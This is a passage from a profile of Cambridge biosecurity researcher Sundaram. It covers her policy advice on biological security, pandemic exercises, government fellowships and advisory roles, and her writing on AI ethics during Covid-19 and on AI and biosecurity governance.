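At first it would develop ways of checking the security risks of research projects from beginning to end, bring academics and civil society into policy, and improve teaching about biological security. They sketched a structure with a steering committee, a small administrative office, one working group on the strategy and others on particular technologies, and an office for contact with industry and researchers. They offered the details as a basis for discussion.

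The rest of their advice follows from a worry that "a static rulebook will quickly become redundant". They wanted risk assessment to begin at the earliest stage of a technology's development, and developers to remain accountable for the technology afterwards, especially when the military was the customer. They asked the government to treat biological security as connected with climate change and environmental damage. They also recommended the kinds of scan that CSER and BioRISC run, including a method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts look into a problem and make private estimates, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of figures. For near-term threats they suggested adding a "red team", whose members think up ways things could go wrong.

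Much of this agrees with the King's report and her DIY biology article. There is some self-interest in the evidence, since academics who run scans and teach biosecurity would benefit from a body that paid for both. As the biosensor team would have recognised, a body that coordinates others may also have no power to decide anything, and Hobson and colleagues describe the proposed body's committees in more detail than its authority over government departments.

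### Existential risk as a field

Some of her work at CSER is about the study of existential risk itself. Research on the subject is hard to keep up with because it is scattered across many disciplines, from astronomy to public health. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, which has 19 authors, presents a bibliography designed to stay up to date. People read abstracts and mark the relevant papers, and a machine learning model uses their choices to pick out likely candidates from new publications. Gorm Shackelford led the project. Sundaram is the fourth author, and since the list isn't alphabetical, she may have contributed more to this paper than to the scans. She later wrote *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* with 13 others, on how the field might develop.

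The report *Hazards with escalation potential* covers how some hazards can grow, or set off others, until they threaten the whole world, and how to govern the forces that drive them. Sundaram is the fifth of seven authors. Her CSER colleagues Lara Mani and Sarah Dryhurst also worked on it, but most of the others came from outside Cambridge, some from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council.

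## What does she do now, and what has she said about AI?

Sundaram is an Assistant Research Professor at two Cambridge centres, CSER and the Centre for Pandemic Risk Management, according to a June 2026 listing by the Centre for Science and Policy. A year earlier she was still a Senior Research Associate, and some university pages are out of date. The Engineering Biology in Cambridge website gives her old title and lists her as a current government policy fellow, although that fellowship was due to end in spring 2025.

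### The Centre for Pandemic Risk Management

The newer centre grew out of a single research programme. In February 2025 the University of Cambridge launched the Engineered Pandemics Risk Management Programme with a £5.25 million donation to its Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). A university fundraising page, *Far-sighted donation enables new initiative to address engineered pandemics*, dates the programme to 2024, perhaps because planning began then. The team hoped the programme would become the core of a larger centre, for which it was still raising funds. By May, when the university advertised for a new programme lead in *Principal Research Associate/Director of Research* (2025), it was calling this the first programme of the Centre for Pandemic Risk Management.

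The programme uses "engineered" broadly, for any pandemic that results from human intervention, whether the pathogen is natural or artificial and whether someone releases it by accident or on purpose. Its researchers think the most likely engineered pandemic would start with the deliberate release of a natural pathogen. Some of them therefore study what makes a pathogen infectious and how the immune system responds, so that they can find existing drugs that might work and design vaccines quickly. Others adapt epidemic models, for example to estimate how much protective equipment a country would need, and some work with officials on policy.

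The programme also examines who might want to cause a pandemic. Rob Doubleday, who directs the Centre for Science and Policy, said at the launch that people often imagine a wide range of groups that want biological weapons and lack only the technical means. He said there had been "very little work" on who these groups might be.

The part of the programme closest to Sundaram's earlier research is the governance of science that could help someone cause a pandemic. Clare Bryant, a Cambridge immunologist who works on the programme, said that scientists are largely responsible for policing their own work, and that genomics and AI are making this harder. In her article on DIY biology, Sundaram wanted policymakers to take self-regulation more seriously. These positions are compatible because a community laboratory growing yeast and a university laboratory studying dangerous viruses pose very different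 risks.

### Pandemic exercises

Sundaram introduced the centre at the Centre for Science and Policy's annual conference on 24 June 2025. She shared a panel with Bryant and Laurie Thraves, head of the National Situation Centre in the Cabinet Office. Alshallal reports in *Navigating future pandemics* that she described the risks of natural outbreaks, laboratory leaks and deliberate misuse, and gave the emergence of HIV in colonial Kinshasa as an example of an engineered pandemic.

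HIV came from animals and nobody designed it, so she presumably meant that conditions in the colonial city helped it spread among people. This stretches the word "engineered" a long way, though it usefully draws attention to conditions that governments can change. But human activity has contributed to most pandemics, and if the term covers them all, it no longer identifies a separate problem.

Sundaram also talked about tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to a fictional emergency. For example, the organisers might announce a cluster of strange pneumonia cases, then a shortage of hospital beds, and ask officials at each stage what they would do. She described an ongoing review of more than 50 such exercises on pandemics. Its early findings were that the exercises often dealt with human diseases, including those that come from animals, and tended to imitate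 recent crises. A government that relied on them could therefore be badly prepared for a different kind of pandemic.

She called for more imaginative scenarios and for better evaluation of what the exercises achieve. Better evaluation may matter more, because an exercise that reveals a shortage of ventilators does little good unless somebody checks a year later whether the government has bought any. Familiar scenarios also have some merit, because officials may take them more seriously, and some of what they practise, such as sharing information between departments, would be useful in any outbreak. The findings were preliminary, and Alshallal gives no figures for how many exercises copied a recent crisis. In the discussion afterwards, someone suggested including measures of public trust in the exercises, since the public may not behave as officials expect.

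Another of her current projects is on One Health biosecurity. One Health treats human, animal and environmental health together. Avian flu shows why this could be useful. Bryant told the conference that the virus was spreading into new species, and recommended vaccinating farm workers to reduce the chance of it passing between people. Such a plan needs experts on wild birds, poultry and human medicine, who often work in different parts of government. If most exercises start with human patients, the officials responsible for animals may get little practice.

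### The Foreign Office fellowship

Before the pandemic centre opened, Sundaram worked part-time in government, on secondment to the Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, lists her in *44 policy fellows to work in government and What Works Network* among the academics it placed in public bodies in October 2023 on 18-month fellowships.

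The unit has existed since January 1965. A minister told Parliament that it studied possible international measures to limit and reduce weapons, and contributed to policy by drawing on the experience of people outside government (Hansard, 1983). Bringing in an academic biologist fits that description.

The Foreign Office wanted someone with scientific expertise because it thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons were under pressure. There had been chemical attacks in Syria and nerve agent attacks in Malaysia and Britain, and officials were increasingly worried that states might develop biological weapons. According to the job description from UKRI (2023), the fellow would brief ministers and officials, support treaty negotiations and work on measures such as export controls. The post took two days a week for the first and last three months, and at least three days a week for the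 year in between.

The fellow would also work on one or both of two themes. The first was following scientific trends and working out what they might mean for arms control. The second was the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1970s treaty that bans these weapons. The convention also promotes "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and it contains assumptions from that time about how scientists work together. A biologist can now email a genetic sequence to a colleague abroad, who can order the DNA from a company. A project might examine how scientists collaborate today and whether work under the treaty reflects that.

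Engineering Biology in Cambridge described Sundaram's task as exploring "the changing landscape of life sciences", which sounds like the first theme. Her public profiles give little more detail, perhaps partly because of the fellowship's terms. The Foreign Office reviews fellows' publications for sensitive material before they are submitted, and fellows remain bound by confidentiality after they leave. The Foreign Office can require changes only on certain grounds, but one of these is possible harm to Britain's relations with other countries, which could cover much of what anyone might write about weapons treaties. Outsiders also can't tell whether her advice changed anything. According to the job description, nobody could guarantee that an academic's recommendations would shape foreign policy.

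### The Biosecurity Leadership Council

In September 2023, a month before the fellowship began, Sundaram joined the new UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. The government had promised such a group in its Biological Security Strategy, on which she and her colleagues had submitted evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the council, and the science minister chaired it.

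According to the UK government's *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council*, the council was a permanent channel between the government and the universities and companies that work in engineering biology. It told officials about emerging risks and helped them agree on proportionate security measures. The government renamed it the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel on 9 January 2025, and Sundaram's Centre for Science and Policy profile still listed her as a member in June 2026.

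The new name makes it clearer that the group only advises. Members can tell a minister that a rule is too weak or too strict, but the government decides whether to change it. In their evidence, Sundaram and her colleagues had wanted a body that would also coordinate policy.

Nine of the 19 members on the government's list came from companies or the industry's trade association. One was the chief executive of Oxitec, whose olive flies Sundaram had written about, and another was a policy researcher at Google DeepMind. The government described the council's advice as impartial, which is hard to ensure when so many members work for firms that new rules might affect, but without them the council would have known less about what companies were doing. Sundaram was one of the academic members, as was Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London.

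AI was part of the council's work from the beginning. The UK government's *First meeting of UK science champions to cement UK leadership* (2023) announced that members would help ministers and officials understand how people were using AI and new techniques for engineering DNA, what the risks were and how to reduce them in a "practical and proportional way". As one of the council's members, Sundaram has therefore had an official role in advising on AI and biology since 2023.

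### On the radio and in Metro

Her best-known media appearances date from 2019, the year before the pandemic. *Will humans survive the century?*, an episode of BBC Radio 4's *Analysis*, examined how likely humanity was to survive dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroid strikes. Sundaram and her CSER colleague Simon Beard were two of the six contributors. According to CSER's notice of the broadcast (2019), a video clip of Sundaram, *Can we survive another pandemic?*, accompanied the episode, though Jesus College lists the clip as though it were a separate programme.

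In May 2019 she wrote an article on artificial diseases for *The Future of Everything*, a series in the newspaper Metro. According to the headline, which Jesus College, Cambridge includes in its list of her work, such diseases will threaten people, but not in the way readers think. An extract from CSER shows that she began with a disaster-movie plot in which an illness escapes from a laboratory "by accident or design" and infects the public. The headline suggests that she went on to question this picture. If so, the article may have anticipated her 2025 talk, in which an engineered pandemic did not need an engineered germ.

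### Ethics in a hurry

Sundaram's main publication on AI is a two-page comment on using AI in the Covid-19 emergency, which she wrote with Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the June 2020 issue of the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The summary in CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020) explains that AI could help with the response, but that scaling it up quickly carried risks. The four argued that urgency did not excuse neglecting ethics, and that people should find ways to do ethics just as urgently.

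They thought this required at least a rapid attempt to foresee risks, ways to make sure an AI system behaves as intended, and continuing oversight by people independent of the project. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care. It would first ask who could be harmed by a wrong prediction, such as patients unlike those in the training data. It would also test the model on its own patients before using it, and someone with no stake in the model would keep checking the results after doctors started relying on it.

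The authors suggested that these steps need not slow anything down, and could bring the benefits sooner by strengthening public trust. That is plausible for tools that need the public's cooperation, such as contact-tracing apps, but less certain for tools that work out of sight in hospitals. If a review finds a serious fault, it should delay the tool and may also reduce trust in it. Sundaram seems to have had this in mind. In a post recorded by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, she wrote that AI tools for Covid-19 "require trust, but must be deserving of that trust".

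The post is one of the few public statements about AI that Sundaram made alone. She was the third of four authors on the article, and the press coverage focused on Whittlestone. In *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, Heaven (2020) reports that Whittlestone wanted technical expertise at every level of AI's development and use, and ethics to become part of how people work on AI. This would help with the problem of speed, because developers would deal with many of the questions while building a system. Sundaram also had good reason to care about speed, because she and the biosensor team had waited for an oversight process that never reached a decision.

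### AI and biosecurity

The 2020 article is about AI as a tool in a public health emergency. Sundaram's current project is on the intersection of AI and biosecurity, which could include AI that helps to detect an outbreak or to cause one. She has been interested in the subject for several years. Engineering Biology in Cambridge mentioned her work on combining AI with engineering biology when it reported her government appointments. Her Jesus College profile describes a project on the overlap between cybersecurity and biosecurity, called *cyberbiosecurity*, which deals with threats to things like genetic databases and automated laboratories.

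These only describe topics, however, and Sundaram does not appear to have published a detailed position on AI and biology in 2025 or 2026. In Alshallal's account of the 2025 conference, only the other two speakers brought up AI. Bryant recommended it for predicting threats, and Thraves described the government's Biothreats Radar, which uses language-processing software to help combine public information with data on hospital admissions and transport.

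Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) examined the risks in more detail in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, consulting 13 experts through interviews, two rounds of surveys and two workshops. Sundaram is not an author of the study, though it cites the government panel she sits on as an example of an existing advisory group.

Sabra and colleagues distinguish large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from biological design tools. Language models can make existing biological knowledge easier to find and use, so they mainly help people with less expertise. Design tools propose new proteins or DNA sequences, and could let a skilled person make something they couldn't make before. The distinction matters for policy because a company that runs a chatbot can make it refuse a dangerous request, but a design tool that scientists download and run on their own computers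 is much harder to control.

When the study appeared in April 2026, researchers still disagreed about how serious the immediate danger was. Some thought existing language models already gave enough guidance for someone to construct a pathogen step by step. Others saw significant risks but did not think a catastrophe was imminent. They also disagreed about whether to regulate the two kinds of AI separately, since the greatest danger might come from using them together. Sabra and colleagues add that the motives of potential attackers matter more as technical barriers fall, which is a good argument for the research Doubleday wants.

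Their experts' advice led them to propose a cycle of four steps:

- raising awareness of the risks
- setting up training and monitoring
- creating rules that can adapt as the technology changes
- strengthening treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention

The group had only thirteen people, and the researchers did not require unanimity for consensus. They also consider all four steps equally important, which does little to help a government with a limited budget decide what to fund first.
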